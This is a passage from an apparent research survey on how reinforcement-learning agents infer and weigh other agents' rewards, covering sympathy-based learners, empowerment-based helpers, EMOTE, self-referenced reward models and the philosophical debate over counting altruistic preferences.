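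Philosophers disagree about how much such rules achieve. Hausman argued in 1995 that the only way to compare the strength of preferences is to give everyone's utilities the same range, and that doing so is unfair. Weintraub explains in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that Hausman took this as a reason not to identify well-being with getting what one prefers. Weintraub rejects Hausman's arguments that this is the only way, and MacAskill and colleagues present their own methods as counterexamples. Sen had already objected in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) that other rules are just as symmetrical, such as setting the worst option at 0 and making all the utilities add up to 1.

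Giving patients an equal say also differs from giving their welfare equal concern. If one patient has far more at stake in life than another, say because of constant severe pain, scaling their rewards to equal variance removes that difference. MacAskill and colleagues allow that someone might want this for fairness, to stop a person with enormously strong preferences from deciding everything. An agent that wants to do the most good would have reason to keep the difference.

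The Observer can instead use a *shared anchor*, an event it assumes matters equally to both agents, such as losing a minute or eating an apple. The agents can still differ about everything else, but the choice of anchor can determine the outcome. If the anchor is a dollar, and a dollar matters more to a poor patient than to a rich one, the Observer will undervalue everything the poor patient wants. The Observer could also assume that the other agent resembles it and use its own reward as the anchor.

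### A weight that changes with the situation

Senadeera, Karimpanal and colleagues (2022), in *Sympathy-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built an agent that infers another agent's reward and combines it with its own. The other agent follows a fixed policy, and the two take turns. The learner sees both agents' positions and actions but only its own rewards. It assumes that the other agent's reward depends on the same features as its own, with unknown weights. It learns as follows:

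1. It trains a network to predict the other agent's actions. The network gives each action a score, and the scores determine the probabilities as in the noisy model with β = 1. The learner treats the scores as a *Q-function*, which gives the expected return of each action in each situation.
2. It estimates the reward for each of the other agent's actions by taking the action's score and subtracting the discounted best score available at that agent's next turn. It then finds the feature weights that best fit these estimates.
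3. It rescales the inferred weights to have the same norm as its own.
4. It trains its policy on the reward w × (own reward) + (1 − w) × (rescaled inferred reward), where w is a selfishness weight between 0 and 1.

The learner recalculates w for every action:

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−cρ))

To find ρ, the learner subtracts its own best expected return after the action from the other agent's. It then divides the result by the largest gap, in either direction, that any of its available actions would lead to. A second network predicts the situations that would follow each action. The constant c sets how strongly w responds to ρ. When the other agent would end up much better off than the learner, w rises and the learner gives more weight to its own reward; w falls when the other agent would end up much worse off. At w = 0.5, both rewards count equally, as with λ = 1.

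The first test used the video game Pacman. The learner played Pacman, and the other agent was a ghost that chased it 80% of the time and moved randomly otherwise. Pacman got a reward of 10 for each pellet it ate, 100 for eating them all and −500 for being killed, and usually lost 1 per step. After eating a power pellet, it could also harm the ghost for a reward of 50, so a selfish Pacman had a reason to attack.

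In mazes of three sizes, the sympathetic Pacman won often and harmed the ghost less than the selfish one did. It also won more often, possibly because always avoiding the ghost is a simpler policy to learn. Some fixed values of w also led to frequent wins with little harm, but others did not. The experiment therefore supports using a variable weight mainly because it avoids the search for a good fixed one.

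In the smallest maze with c = 1, w averaged 0.27 for actions that harmed the ghost and 0.86 for actions that got Pacman killed. These correspond to altruism weights of about 2.7 and 0.16. But the inferred reward probably did more than w to protect the ghost. Pacman inferred that being harmed was worth −290 to the ghost. With w = 0.27, harming the ghost was therefore worth 0.27 × 50 − 0.73 × 290, or about −198, to Pacman. That value would have stayed negative for any w below 0.85. This may explain why changing c made little difference in the Pacman game, except when c was zero.

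The value of 0.86 for w also suggests a fault in the calculation. Senadeera and colleagues intended ρ to stay between −1 and 1, which for c = 1 would keep w between 0.27 and 0.73. Reaching 0.86 requires a ρ of about 1.8, which could happen if the second network failed to predict how badly Pacman was about to do.

A deeper problem is that ρ depends on which agent is better off, so computing it requires comparing their reward levels. The learner rescales the inferred reward in step 3, but the formula for ρ uses the unscaled scores. Those scores also have no fixed zero, because choices reveal only the differences between them. Senadeera and colleagues assume that the two agents' rewards are in comparable ranges. If they are not, w may mostly reflect how well the learner is doing.

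The same maze shows how equal norms can spread an error. Pacman inferred that the ghost lost 257 points with every step, almost as much as from being harmed. This step penalty made up about 40% of the total weight. If the penalty were real, Pacman could also help the ghost by ending the game quickly, even by dying.

The second test used two gridworlds in which each agent collected pellets of its own color. Only the learner could open a door, at a cost of 1. In the first gridworld, the other agent couldn't reach any of its pellets until the door was open. In the second, one of its pellets was behind the door. The table shows the rescaled weights the learner inferred for the other agent.

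| Feature | First gridworld | Second gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| Other agent eats a pellet | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Learner eats a pellet | −1.7 | −3.3 |
| Door opens (first) or is open (second) | 10.8 | −2.3 |
| Other agent wins | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Step | −1.9 | −4.2 |

A selfish learner had no reason to open the door, but the sympathetic one opened it in both gridworlds, somewhat less often in the second. In the first, it wrongly inferred that the other agent valued the open door itself, when the door was only a means to the pellets. This mistake did no harm there, but the same learner would also give up some of its own reward to open a door to an empty room.

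In the second gridworld, the learner inferred that the other agent disliked it when the learner ate its own pellets, and gave this a weight of −3.3. The other agent had little or no influence over whether that happened, so its behavior contained hardly any evidence about the weight. A pellet was worth 10 to the learner, so with this weight, eating one becomes unattractive when w is below 0.25. Larger values of c made the learner open the door more often and win less often. Senadeera and colleagues attribute the lost wins to the negative weight combined with lower values of w.

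Giving weight to another's reward can also benefit an agent that cares only about itself. *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Interacting with Humans* (Shapira and Azaria, 2022) found that people are hard to model accurately from limited data, and that an agent trained to exploit an inaccurate model does poorly. In two domains, an agent that maximized a mixture of its own and the human's utility earned more for itself than agents that ignored the human's utility.

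### Acting on several possible rewards

Senadeera and colleagues' learner treats its single estimate of the other agent's reward as correct. An Observer could instead consider several possible rewards and their probabilities, like the 76% for the flower and 24% for the tree in the park. *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) studies an agent that completes a task and then leaves the environment to others. When it finishes, it gets an extra reward for the state it leaves behind, based on a probability distribution over how much the others value that state.

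They propose several rules, and we can apply three of them to the donation game. Suppose player 1 thinks there is an 80% chance that a transfusion is worth 3 to player 2, and a 20% chance that it makes player 2 ill and is worth −3.

- Under the *expected value* rule, the gift is worth 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.8 to player 2, so player 1 gives if λ is above 0.56.
- Under the *worst-case* rule, the gift counts as −3, so player 1 keeps at any positive λ.
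- Under the *no-harm* rule, losses count but gains do not. The gift is therefore worth 0.8 × 0 − 0.2 × 3 = −0.6, and player 1 keeps.

The no-harm rule never justifies an agent giving up some of its own reward to help others. Alamdari and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that plays with a doll and then leaves it for others. Under the expected value rule, the agent leaves the doll close to most of them. Under the worst-case rule, it minimizes the longest distance between the doll and any of them. Under the no-harm rule, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would disadvantage one agent.

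They also use a separate altruism weight for each agent, called a caring coefficient. In one example, the shortest path to an exit crosses a neighbor's garden, and the neighbor loses 20 each time someone walks through. With a weight of 0 on the neighbor, the agent crosses the garden, and with a weight of 1 it takes a longer path. With a weight of 10, it also spends 50 on a fence to keep out the next agent. An Observer that inferred the neighbor's reward as ten times its true size would build the same fence, spending 50 to prevent a loss of 20.

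Errors of scale don't always matter this much. In another experiment, two agents needed the same key to finish their tasks. If the first agent left with the key, it got −24 and the second got −123. If it returned the key on its way out, they got −25 and −33. Returning the key lowered the first agent's reward by 1 and raised the second's by 90, so it was worthwhile if the first agent gave the second's reward a weight above 1/90. The first agent let the second use the key first only when that weight was above 1, and their rewards were then −33 and −25. Between these thresholds, the inferred scale could change by a factor of up to 90 without affecting what the first agent did.

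Averaging over possible rewards also creates a problem of scale, because the rewards need a common unit and a very unlikely one can determine the average if it is large enough. If there is a 99.9% chance that the transfusion is worth 3 and a 0.1% chance that it is worth −10,000, its expected value is about −7. MacAskill and colleagues describe the same problem with moral theories. Someone almost certain of utilitarianism could still be unable to lie to save billions of lives, because of a tiny credence in a theory on which lying is almost infinitely bad. Rescaling the possible rewards to similar sizes would prevent this. But if there really is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fatal reaction, the large number is accurate and player 1 should not shrink it. The worst-case rule is even more sensitive to extreme values, since it ignores probabilities and uses only the most pessimistic hypothesis.

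Alamdari and colleagues assume that the agent already has the probability distribution and don't address how to obtain a realistic one. They acknowledge that different agents' rewards may be on very different scales. Their agent counts the effects on others only when it finishes, so it may put off finishing to avoid a penalty. They prove that this can't happen if the agent doesn't discount the future, receives a negative reward at every step and has some policy that is certain to finish.

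### Helping by enlarging the other's options

An agent might avoid these problems by not inferring a reward. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, train a helper to give another agent, the leader, as much choice as possible. They assume that agents with very different final goals often want the same things along the way, such as resources and freedom of movement. If so, giving the leader more choice will usually help it, whatever its goal.

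They measure choice in three ways. *Discrete choice* is the number of states the leader can reach within n steps. *Entropic choice* is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the leader's state n steps later, so it also accounts for how likely each state is. *Immediate choice* is the entropy of the leader's next action, which is much easier to calculate.

In a small grid, the leader could reach an apple only while the helper stood on a switch that held a door open. The helper learned to stand on the switch if it looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to the future. In a more complex game, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. A helper that maximized the leader's immediate choice earned the leader about as much reward as a helper trained on the leader's reward. In a game of tag, three such choice-maximizing helpers protected the leader from its pursuers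 better than helpers trained on its reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues think this was because the helpers got feedback from the leader's choice at every step, but from its reward mainly when it was caught.

These are good results for helpers that never learned what the leader wanted. But in both of the larger games, the researchers calculated immediate choice from the leader's policy instead of having the helper estimate it by watching the leader.

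Oddly, a leader that knows exactly what it wants also has very little immediate choice. Suppose the leader goes to its favorite apple 95% of the time and to each of two others 2.5% of the time. The entropy is 0.23. If the helper destroys the favorite and the leader then picks equally between the other two, the entropy rises to 0.69, so by this measure the helper has tripled the leader's choice by removing the apple it wanted most.

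In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues (2024) maximize a person's *empowerment*, which measures how much the person's actions affect what happens later. Suppose someone presses each of two buttons half the time. If each button opens a different room, we can tell from the button they pressed which room will open, and the empowerment is ln 2, or about 0.69. If one of the two rooms opens at random whichever button they press, the empowerment is zero, even though each room still opens half the time.

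To estimate empowerment, the method learns to predict future states both with and without knowing the person's current action. The helper gets a reward when knowing the action improves the prediction. Myers and colleagues calculate empowerment from what the person actually does, rather than everything they could do, so that the helper focuses on outcomes the person is likely to pursue.

They also prove that if the person chooses noisily with rationality parameter β, and the helper looks far enough ahead, the person's average reward is at least e/β times the square root of the empowerment. The theorem assumes that every state is reachable and that the person's possible rewards are spread evenly over the states. The average is over all those possible rewards, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the helper will benefit a person with a particular goal.

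The researchers tested the method in Overcooked, a game in which two players prepare dishes together. A policy trained to imitate people's recorded play took the human's role. The table gives the average reward in three kitchens. AvE is an earlier empowerment method by Du and colleagues.

| Kitchen | Myers and colleagues' helper | Reward inference | AvE | Random helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
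| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In the cramped room, a helper that acted on an inferred reward did much worse than one that acted at random, so a bad inference can be worse than none. The comparison covers only one method of reward inference, though, and Myers and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test their helper with real people. Their helper also has to see a person's actions, which may be difficult in practice.

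None of these choice-based helpers had a goal of its own. A helper with its own goal would have to decide how much of its own reward to give up for each additional option, and it could not infer that rate from any behavior.

The other agent also doesn't always want more options. In one of Franzmeyer and colleagues' grids, the apple was at the end of a dead-end corridor. A helper that didn't look far enough ahead blocked the entrance, because the leader would have fewer options inside. Looking further ahead solved the problem for that helper, but AvE blocked the corridor at two of the three reported horizons, including the longest.

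A longer horizon may not help with people, because they sometimes want things that limit their options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child and then has far fewer places to go on vacation. A helper that maximized the family's options might try to prevent them from having the child. Similarly, a patient who refuses a transfusion on religious grounds may have many more options if they receive it and survive. A helper that counted only those options would favor the transfusion, even though the refusal is clear evidence of what the patient wants.

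## Can an agent use its own reward as a model of another's?

An agent can learn from experience what earns it rewards, so it always has at least one reward function to start from. In the one-shot donation game, player 1 can't learn from player 2's choices what a gift is worth to player 2. But if player 1 has had transfusions that were each worth 3 to it, it can assume that b is 3 for player 2 too.

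This assumption supplies the missing non-strategic component. It puts both rewards on one scale, so player 1 doesn't have to guess β or choose a rescaling rule. It also replaces many candidate rewards with one. Player 2 doesn't have to choose well, because player 1 evaluates what happens to player 2 rather than its actions.

Player 1 has to assume that player 2 shares its values, but not that they are in the same circumstances. Suppose player 2's blood already contains the factor, so a gift is worth nothing to player 2. Player 1 can still judge this correctly if it can see the state of player 2's blood and has once had a transfusion it didn't need. But it will misjudge what a transfusion is worth to a patient with religious objections, because that patient would value it differently from player 1 even in the same circumstances.

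### Imagining oneself in the other's place

In *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Raileanu, Denton and colleagues used an agent's own policy as its model of another agent. The agent first learns to pursue every goal the game allows. To infer another agent's goal, it runs its own policy on that agent's observations and looks for the goal that would have made it act the same way. In the park, an Observer that had learned to walk to both the flower and the tree would work out its own next step toward each from the visitor's position, then compare those steps with the one the visitor took. This is inverse planning with the Observer's own policy as the planner. It only works for goals that the Observer can pursue itself, and it still assumes that the visitor acts much as the Observer would.

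Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, removed the reliance on the other agent's actions. After each step, their agent constructs an imaginary state in which it and the other agent have switched places, and estimates how much it could earn from there. It then trains its policy toward

w × (own reward + γ × best return from own next state) + (1 − w) × γ × (best return from the switched state),

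where w is a selfishness weight, as in the sympathy framework, but fixed in advance.

In the first test, a robot shared a room with a cat that moved at random. The robot earned a reward of 1 for every step it stayed in operation, up to 500 steps. When the two collided, the one above or to the right harmed the other. A harmed robot stopped working, and a harmed cat left the room. Less selfish robots, those with a lower w, harmed the cat less often. They also learned more slowly and survived for less time on average during training, because a selfish robot that got rid of the cat could no longer be harmed. The less selfish robots eventually learned to survive without harming the cat.

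IRL would have done badly here because the noisy model interprets random movement as a sign that an agent values all its actions equally. The Observer would therefore infer that the cat doesn't mind being harmed. The empathic robot avoids this mistake because its own reward reflects how bad a collision is for a robot. It still makes a smaller mistake, since it values the cat's position by how long a skilled robot could survive there.

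In the second test, a robot and a randomly moving human collected nine batteries. The first battery each of them collected was worth 1 to that collector, the second 0.9, and so on. A robot that took all nine would earn 5.4, while a split of five and four would earn the two a total of 7.4. The robot could see how many batteries each of them had, so if it had six, it could tell that the next one was worth 0.4 to itself and 1 to a human with none. At w = 1 the robot hoarded batteries, at w = 0.25 it ended up with fewer than the human, and at w = 0.5 the division was most equal.

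Bussmann and colleagues programmed by hand the step in which the robot puts itself in the cat's place, and the robot had to know where the cat was even when it couldn't see the cat. They also acknowledge that some rewards carry over between agents better than others. Most agents with bodies have reason to avoid a fall, but a robot that gains by plugging itself into a wall socket would be wrong to assume that a cat would gain from it too.

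### Translating the other's goals into one's own

People who dislike liquorice can still understand someone else's enjoyment of it by thinking of their own enjoyment of chocolate. *EMOTE* (Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a method for agents that want different objects. The method assumes that for everything one agent values, the other values something about as much.

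Suppose the learner wants green pellets and another agent wants red ones. The other agent has a red pellet on its left and a green one below, and moves left. In its place, the learner would have moved down. A network called the Imagination Network alters the scene until the learner would have moved left too, for example by swapping the colors. The learner then looks up how much it would value moving left in the altered scene and attributes that value to the other agent. The learner turns these values into a reward the same way the sympathetic learner in the previous section does.

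Training penalizes the network for producing altered scenes in which the learner would have acted differently from the other agent, and also for changing the scene. Without the second penalty, the network could produce any scene that led the learner to take the same action as the other agent.

The researchers compared this with their earlier sympathetic learner, which rescales the inferred reward to an equal norm. In two assistive games, the learner could press a button to open a door for the other agent. In two adversarial games, the other agent could harm the learner, but pressing a button let the learner harm the other agent for a while and earn a reward for it. One version of EMOTE altered each square of the scene separately, and the other altered the whole image. A fifth learner used a hand-written rule that swapped the pellets' colors and hid the button.

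| Game | Measure | Selfish | Sympathetic | EMOTE, by square | EMOTE, whole image | Hand-written rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive 1 | Opened door | 44% | 99% | 99% | 83% | 100% |
| | Won | 80% | 93% | 93% | 92% | 93% |
| Assistive 2 | Opened door | 9% | 17% | 40% | 38% | 19% |
| | Won | 89% | 92% | 94% | 92% | 92% |
| Adversarial 1 | Harmed other | 50% | 45% | 24% | 17% | 10% |
| | Won | 46% | 26% | 40% | 41% | 34% |
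| Adversarial 2 | Harmed other | 29% | 12% | 10% | 12% | 3% |
| | Won | 73% | 31% | 44% | 47% | 33% |

Many of these figures have margins of 10 to 15 percentage points, so the smaller differences mean little. The clearest improvement was in the first adversarial game, where the sympathetic learner failed to infer that the other agent disliked being harmed. EMOTE inferred a strong dislike, similar to the learner's own. It also learned the button's role. When the button was off, which gave the other agent the power to do harm, the network usually generated an imagined state with the button on, which gives the learner that power.

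EMOTE's success in the second assistive game is less convincing. The learner opened the door twice as often with EMOTE as with the hand-written rule, which treated the button as irrelevant to the other agent. This may be partly because EMOTE wrongly treated the button as something the other agent wanted. The button was in front of the door, and the other agent had a pellet behind the door. The other agent moved toward the door much as the learner moves toward its own pellets, so the network sometimes turned the button into a pellet.

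Senadeera and colleagues present EMOTE as a way to infer a unique reward. It narrows the candidates only because the learner has a single value function to translate into, which doesn't make the inferred reward correct. They acknowledge that the translation fails if the other agent's goals are much more complex than the learner's or have no counterpart among them, as when one agent collects objects and the other explores.

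### Scoring others with a learned reward model

Mohamed and colleagues go back to the simpler assumption that all agents have the same reward function. Each of their agents trains a *reward model* to predict its own reward from its observation, its action and its next observation. The agent can see other agents' observations and actions but not their rewards, so it estimates those rewards by applying its model to what it sees. The same model can work for every agent because each observation is centered on the agent that makes it.

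An agent that spends all its time cleaning in Clean Up could forget how much reward an apple gives. Each agent therefore stores up to 2,048 of its own rewarded experiences and keeps training on them. It also keeps a running total of each agent's estimated rewards, with older rewards counting for less. In some versions it adds a *look-ahead*, its estimate of how much reward it would get from now on in the other agent's place. Without the look-ahead, an agent that has just cleaned the river appears badly off, even though apples will soon grow for it.

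These totals are the inputs to one of three social preferences. Let x be the agent's own total, y the average of the others' totals, and *a* the strength of the preference. Each formula below gives the amount added to the agent's own reward.

- **Empathetic influence:** a × y. The agent benefits when the others do, as with the altruism weight λ.
- **Social value orientation:** a × (cos φ × x + sin φ × y). The angle φ sets the balance between the agent and the others. At 0° only its own total counts, and at 45° both count equally.
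- **Inequity aversion:** −e × (average amount by which others are ahead) − g × (average amount by which others are behind). The weights e and g correspond to envy and guilt. Others who are behind the agent count as 0 in the first average, and others who are ahead of it count as 0 in the second.

Suppose an agent has a total of 4 and two others have 1 and 7, so y is also 4. With a = 0.5, empathetic influence adds 2, and social value orientation at 45° adds 2.8. With e = 0.1 and g = 0.5, inequity aversion subtracts 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.9. If all three agents had 4, the first two preferences would add the same amounts and inequity aversion would subtract nothing.

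Mohamed and colleagues used the estimates in two ways. In *Self-Referenced Reward*, the agent adds the social term to its reward and learns as usual. *Self-Referenced Advantage* changes the policy update instead of the reward. An agent normally makes an action more likely if things then went better for it than it expected. With this method, it also considers whether things went better for the others than it would have expected in their place. Under inequity aversion, it gives less weight to how things went for itself and more to how they went for the agents it is ahead of.

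The comparison agents added the same social terms to their rewards but computed them from everyone's true rewards. Those with inequity aversion are the agents of Hughes and colleagues. The researchers tuned each type of agent on a few runs, then trained it from scratch on eight random seeds they had not used for tuning.

### Results in three games

In Escape Room, each of five agents can stay put, pull a lever and lose 1, or go to a door. If at least three pull the lever at once, the door opens and everyone at the door gets 10. The best possible total is 2 × 10 − 3 = 17, but no agent gains by pulling the lever. Agents without a social preference earned about 0. With the true rewards, agents reached 17 with either empathetic influence or inequity aversion. Self-referenced agents also reached 17 with inequity aversion in the reward, and averaged 15.7 with empathetic influence in the policy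 update. They never cooperated with inequity aversion in the policy update, because that version doesn't penalize being ahead.

The same three agents pulled the lever every time. To spread the burden among the agents, Mohamed and colleagues gave each one a record of everyone's estimated returns in past episodes and reduced its gains whenever it had been ahead. With inequity aversion in the reward, the poorest agent gained 1.27 per episode instead of losing 1, but the total fell to 13.1. The agents had no way to agree on whose turn it was. Each pulled the lever first about 35% of the time, and independent choices at that rate produce exactly three pullers only 18% of the time, which matches the observed rate.

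How agents share differs most in Clean Up. *Nash welfare* is the geometric mean of the agents' returns, adjusted slightly to allow for zeros. If five agents get 300 apples each, both the average and Nash welfare are 300. If four get 375 each and the fifth gets none, the average is still 300 but Nash welfare falls to 114.

| Preference | Rewards of others | Total apples | Poorest agent | Nash welfare |
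|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not used | 248 | 5 | 37 |
| Empathetic influence | True | 1,530 | 0 | 70 |
| | Estimated, in the reward | 1,512 | 0 | 85 |
| | Estimated, in the policy update | 1,286 | 83 | 214 |
| Social value orientation | True | 1,405 | 5 | 65 |
| | Estimated, in the policy update | 1,205 | 84 | 210 |
| Inequity aversion | True | 964 | 96 | 178 |
| | Estimated, in the reward with look-ahead | 1,353 | 252 | 270 |

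The researchers chose these settings for their total output during tuning. The agents that gathered 1,530 apples split into eaters and cleaners, with the two poorest doing 96% of the cleaning. The self-referenced agents with inequity aversion gathered about 12% less, and each ate about a fifth of the apples. But the two poorest still did 51% of the cleaning, compared with an equal share of 40%. The difference in output is within the margins of error, but the difference in Nash welfare is far outside them. One other setting with true rewards, chosen for Nash welfare, averaged 1,710 apples with a margin of error of 499, and it also left the poorest agent with nothing.

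The experiment shows that agents with the same values can learn to cooperate in this game without anyone reporting their rewards, but not that estimated rewards make agents fairer than true ones. With empathetic influence in the reward, agents using estimates left the poorest agent with nothing, just as those using true rewards did. The look-ahead roughly doubled the output of the inequity-averse agents that used estimates, so without it they would have gathered fewer apples than those using true rewards. The table includes no agents that combined true rewards with the look-ahead or the changed policy update, and such agents might have shared just as well.

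Self-referenced agents did less well in Commons Harvest, where seven agents eat apples that grow back only if other apples remain nearby. An agent can also fire a beam, which lowers its own reward by 1 and the reward of any agent it hits by 50. Agents without a social preference gathered 211 apples. The best self-referenced agents, with empathetic influence in the policy update, gathered 416. Agents that used others' true rewards gathered 657 with the same preference and 744 with social value orientation. Mohamed and colleagues attribute the shortfall partly to the reward model, which relied on image features learned for another purpose and was dominated by the large beam penalty.

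The extra output with true rewards was not widely shared. With empathetic influence, one agent took about 560 of the 657 apples, and Nash welfare was 6, compared with 36 for the self-referenced agents. But Nash welfare is weak evidence of concern for others in this game, because the highest value, 42, came from agents that only rescaled their own rewards and ignored everyone else's. True rewards could also make results much worse. With inequity aversion, the agents' total averaged −1,935, which is only possible if they fired at one another.

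In another set of experiments, each agent saw only the 15 × 15 squares around it. With empathetic influence in the policy update, self-referenced agents still gathered about 1,280 apples in Clean Up, against about 1,900 with true rewards. The inequity-averse agents, which had shared well before, gathered none, even though their reward estimates had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the true rewards. The look-ahead caused the collapse because it required an agent to judge another's prospects from a view of the map that it might never have had itself. An agent could therefore estimate another's rewards accurately and still misjudge how well off it was. Agents with true rewards also gathered none when the look-ahead was added.

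### When the other agent has different values

The near-perfect estimates depend on the agents having the same reward function. To test agents with different reward functions, Mohamed and colleagues made apples worth 2 instead of 1 to two of the five agents in Clean Up. A self-referenced agent then values everyone's apples as much as its own. The poorest agent still did better than with true rewards, getting 101 instead of 1 with empathetic influence and 224 instead of 117 with inequity aversion.

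But no method led the agents to divide the apples according to how much each agent valued them. The two agents that valued apples more ate about as many as the others, so their returns were about twice as high, even when everyone could see the true rewards. The test therefore can't show whether self-reference would mislead an agent that otherwise takes such differences into account. The researchers had kept the settings they chose for identical agents, and they suggest that making the agents more averse to being ahead might provide a real test.

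How an agent should respond to such a difference depends on its social preference. Suppose there are 1,200 apples. An agent that wants the highest total return would give all the apples to the two agents that value them at 2, for a total of 2,400. An agent that wants equal returns would give those two only 150 apples each and the other three 300 each. A self-referenced agent that wants equal returns would give everyone 240, because it values all apples alike and so compares only the number each agent gets.

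This is still a mild difference, because all five agents want apples. If a co-player's rewards come from different events, the agent's own reward model may assign no value to what matters most to the co-player. If player 1 learned a model from its own treatment and applied it to the patient who refuses transfusions, the model would recommend the transfusion every time, with no uncertainty about the benefit. EMOTE could take the refusal into account, because it is fitted to the patient's actions. But it would have to match the refusal to something player 1 avoids, so it might understate the patient's objection if nothing matters as much to player 1.

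### One's own reward as a starting point

Bussmann and colleagues suggest that an agent meeting a new kind of agent could use its own values as a prior for the other's, then correct that prior by applying IRL to the other's behavior. Mohamed and colleagues propose the same remedy as future work.

Suppose player 1 values a transfusion at 3 and thinks there is an 80% chance that player 2 does too, and a 20% chance that it is worth −3 to player 2. Player 2 will receive a transfusion unless it pays 1 to be left off the list of recipients. With β = 1, player 2 pays 2% of the time if the transfusion is worth 3 to it and 88% of the time if the transfusion is worth −3. If player 2 pays, the probability that it doesn't want the transfusion rises from 20% to 92%. The expected benefit to player 2 falls from 1.8 to about −2.5, so player 1 should keep at any positive altruism weight.

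The correction works only if player 2 can affect whether it receives the gift. In the one-shot donation game it can't, so player 1 remains 80% confident however long it watches. Player 1 uses its own reward to fill in what player 2's behavior leaves undetermined, so observing that behavior can't correct this part if it is wrong. The correction also fails if player 1 starts certain that others are like itself, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero. People seem prone to a milder form of this error. Mohamed and colleagues cite psychological research in which people assumed that others shared their preferences and adjusted too little from their own point of view.

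Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026), in *Artificial Empathy*, tested something close to this remedy on a small scale. They trained a network to collect food on a grid, then used it as the starting point for modeling another agent, which was heading for the lower-left edge. The system's only input was the changing grid, which also contained a decoy moving at random. The system adjusted its copy of the food-collecting network to predict what would happen next, with a penalty for changing it too much. Over five runs, it learned to imitate the edge-seeking agent far better than a random walk would and came close to that agent's own performance.

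The result is encouraging because the two tasks had different goals. But the system recovered only a policy, and the experiment didn't use that policy to help anyone. Kuhn and colleagues compared its performance only with a random walk and the original agent, so we can't tell how much the starting point contributed. They also haven't tested how well the method works when the two agents differ more.

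*Combining Theory of Mind and Kindness for Self-Supervised Human-AI Alignment* (Hewson, 2024) proposes a version for language models. The model would take the other person's perspective by swapping the names attached to the messages in a conversation, predict that person's response, and learn to maximize the reward it expects them to receive. The proposal assumes that people's rewards resemble the model's own. The paper includes no experiments and leaves open how the model would infer the rewards of people who differ from it.

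## How can an agent's own interests be told apart from its concern for others?

Suppose an Observer has a gift for one of two players, worth 4 to player 1 or 3 to player 2. Player 2 is selfish, but player 1 has an altruism weight of 1 and so pursues r₁ + r₂. If the Observer adds up what the two players pursue, it gets

(r₁ + r₂) + r₂ = r₁ + 2r₂.

In this sum, a gift to player 2 counts as 6, so the Observer gives it to player 2, although player 1 would have gained more. Player 1 misses out because it is kind. If player 1 were spiteful instead, with λ = −1, the sum would be r₁ − r₂ + r₂ = r₁, and player 2's interests would not count.

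In a larger group where everyone cares about the average of the others' rewards, the sum weights each agent's reward by 1 plus the others' average altruism weight. This is harmless if all agents are equally altruistic, but otherwise the least altruistic agent gets the most weight. With one altruist (λ = 1) among four selfish agents, each selfish agent gets a weight of 1.25 and the altruist gets 1.

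### Should concern for others count?

BLTC Research's *Preference* summarizes a distinction that Ronald Dworkin drew in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). A personal preference is about what I do or get, and an external preference is about what other people do or get. Dworkin argued that equal consideration for individuals means respecting their personal preferences and ignoring their external ones, because counting both would be double counting. The economist Ng also argues that social evaluation should ignore concern for others' welfare, whether altruistic or malicious.

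In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, Harsanyi excludes only antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy and malice. He bases moral obligations on goodwill toward everybody, and no amount of goodwill toward one person can oblige us to help them hurt another out of malice. Applied to the gift, his rule would raise a weight of −1 to 0 but leave a weight of 1 unchanged, so player 2 would still count twice when player 1 is kind.

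Harsanyi cites J. J. C. Smart for the contrary view that malicious pleasure is bad only because of the harm it leads to. Smart imagined a universe whose only inhabitant enjoys the false belief that others are in torment, and judged it better than an empty universe.

Ignoring kind preferences can also lead to an outcome that neither player wants. If player 1's altruism weight is 2, it would rather player 2 had the gift, since 2 × 3 is more than 4. Player 2 wants the gift too, but an Observer that counts only intrinsic rewards would give it to player 1. Player 1 could correct this by passing the gift on, but some gifts can't be passed on.

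It is also unclear where player 1's own interests end. Ng considers cases where caring about others makes a person's preferences diverge from their own welfare. If player 1 is happier when player 2 is well, that happiness is part of player 1's welfare and arguably counts among its own interests. But player 1 may make the same choices whether or not helping makes it happier.

An Observer needs to know r and λ separately, whichever side is right. Player 1 pursues r₁ + λr₂ when it is with player 2, but r₁ + λr₃ when it is with player 3. If the Observer knows only the first sum, it can't tell what player 1 will want when it is with player 3.

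### One objective with two unknowns

Villin and Dimitrakakis write the objective of agent i in a group of n agents as

R_i(s, a) = r_i(s, a_i) + (λ_i / (n − 1)) × Σ r_k(s, a_k),

where s is the state, a_i is the agent's own action, and the sum runs over the other agents. If every λ is −1, the objectives add up to zero, and if every λ is n − 1, they are identical. The model therefore includes zero-sum and fully cooperative games as special cases.

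Intrinsic rewards depend only on the state and the agent's own action, so player 1 can affect player 2's intrinsic reward only by changing the state. The benefit of a gift, for example, must be assigned to a state such as "player 2 has just received a gift". In their theoretical analysis, Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that the agents are in a quantal response equilibrium and that the Observer knows β, which is the same for all agents.

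Even an Observer that knows every λ can recover the intrinsic rewards only up to potential shaping if it watches a single group. The shaping is calculated with the partners' usual behavior. The same ambiguity earlier let an Observer mistake a partner's habit of returning gifts for something that player 2 enjoyed.

Watching player 2 with a second partner can show that it is a mistake to think player 2 enjoys having given. If it did, it would give just as often to a partner that never returns gifts, but it gives to that partner less often.

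### What a change of company reveals

Observing a player with new partners can also distinguish altruism from enjoyment of giving. A player that gives 73% of the time may, as before, have an altruism weight of 2/3 or simply enjoy giving. If its new partner's blood already contains the factor, an altruistic player gives only 27% of the time, because the gift no longer helps anyone, while a player that enjoys giving still gives 73% of the time.

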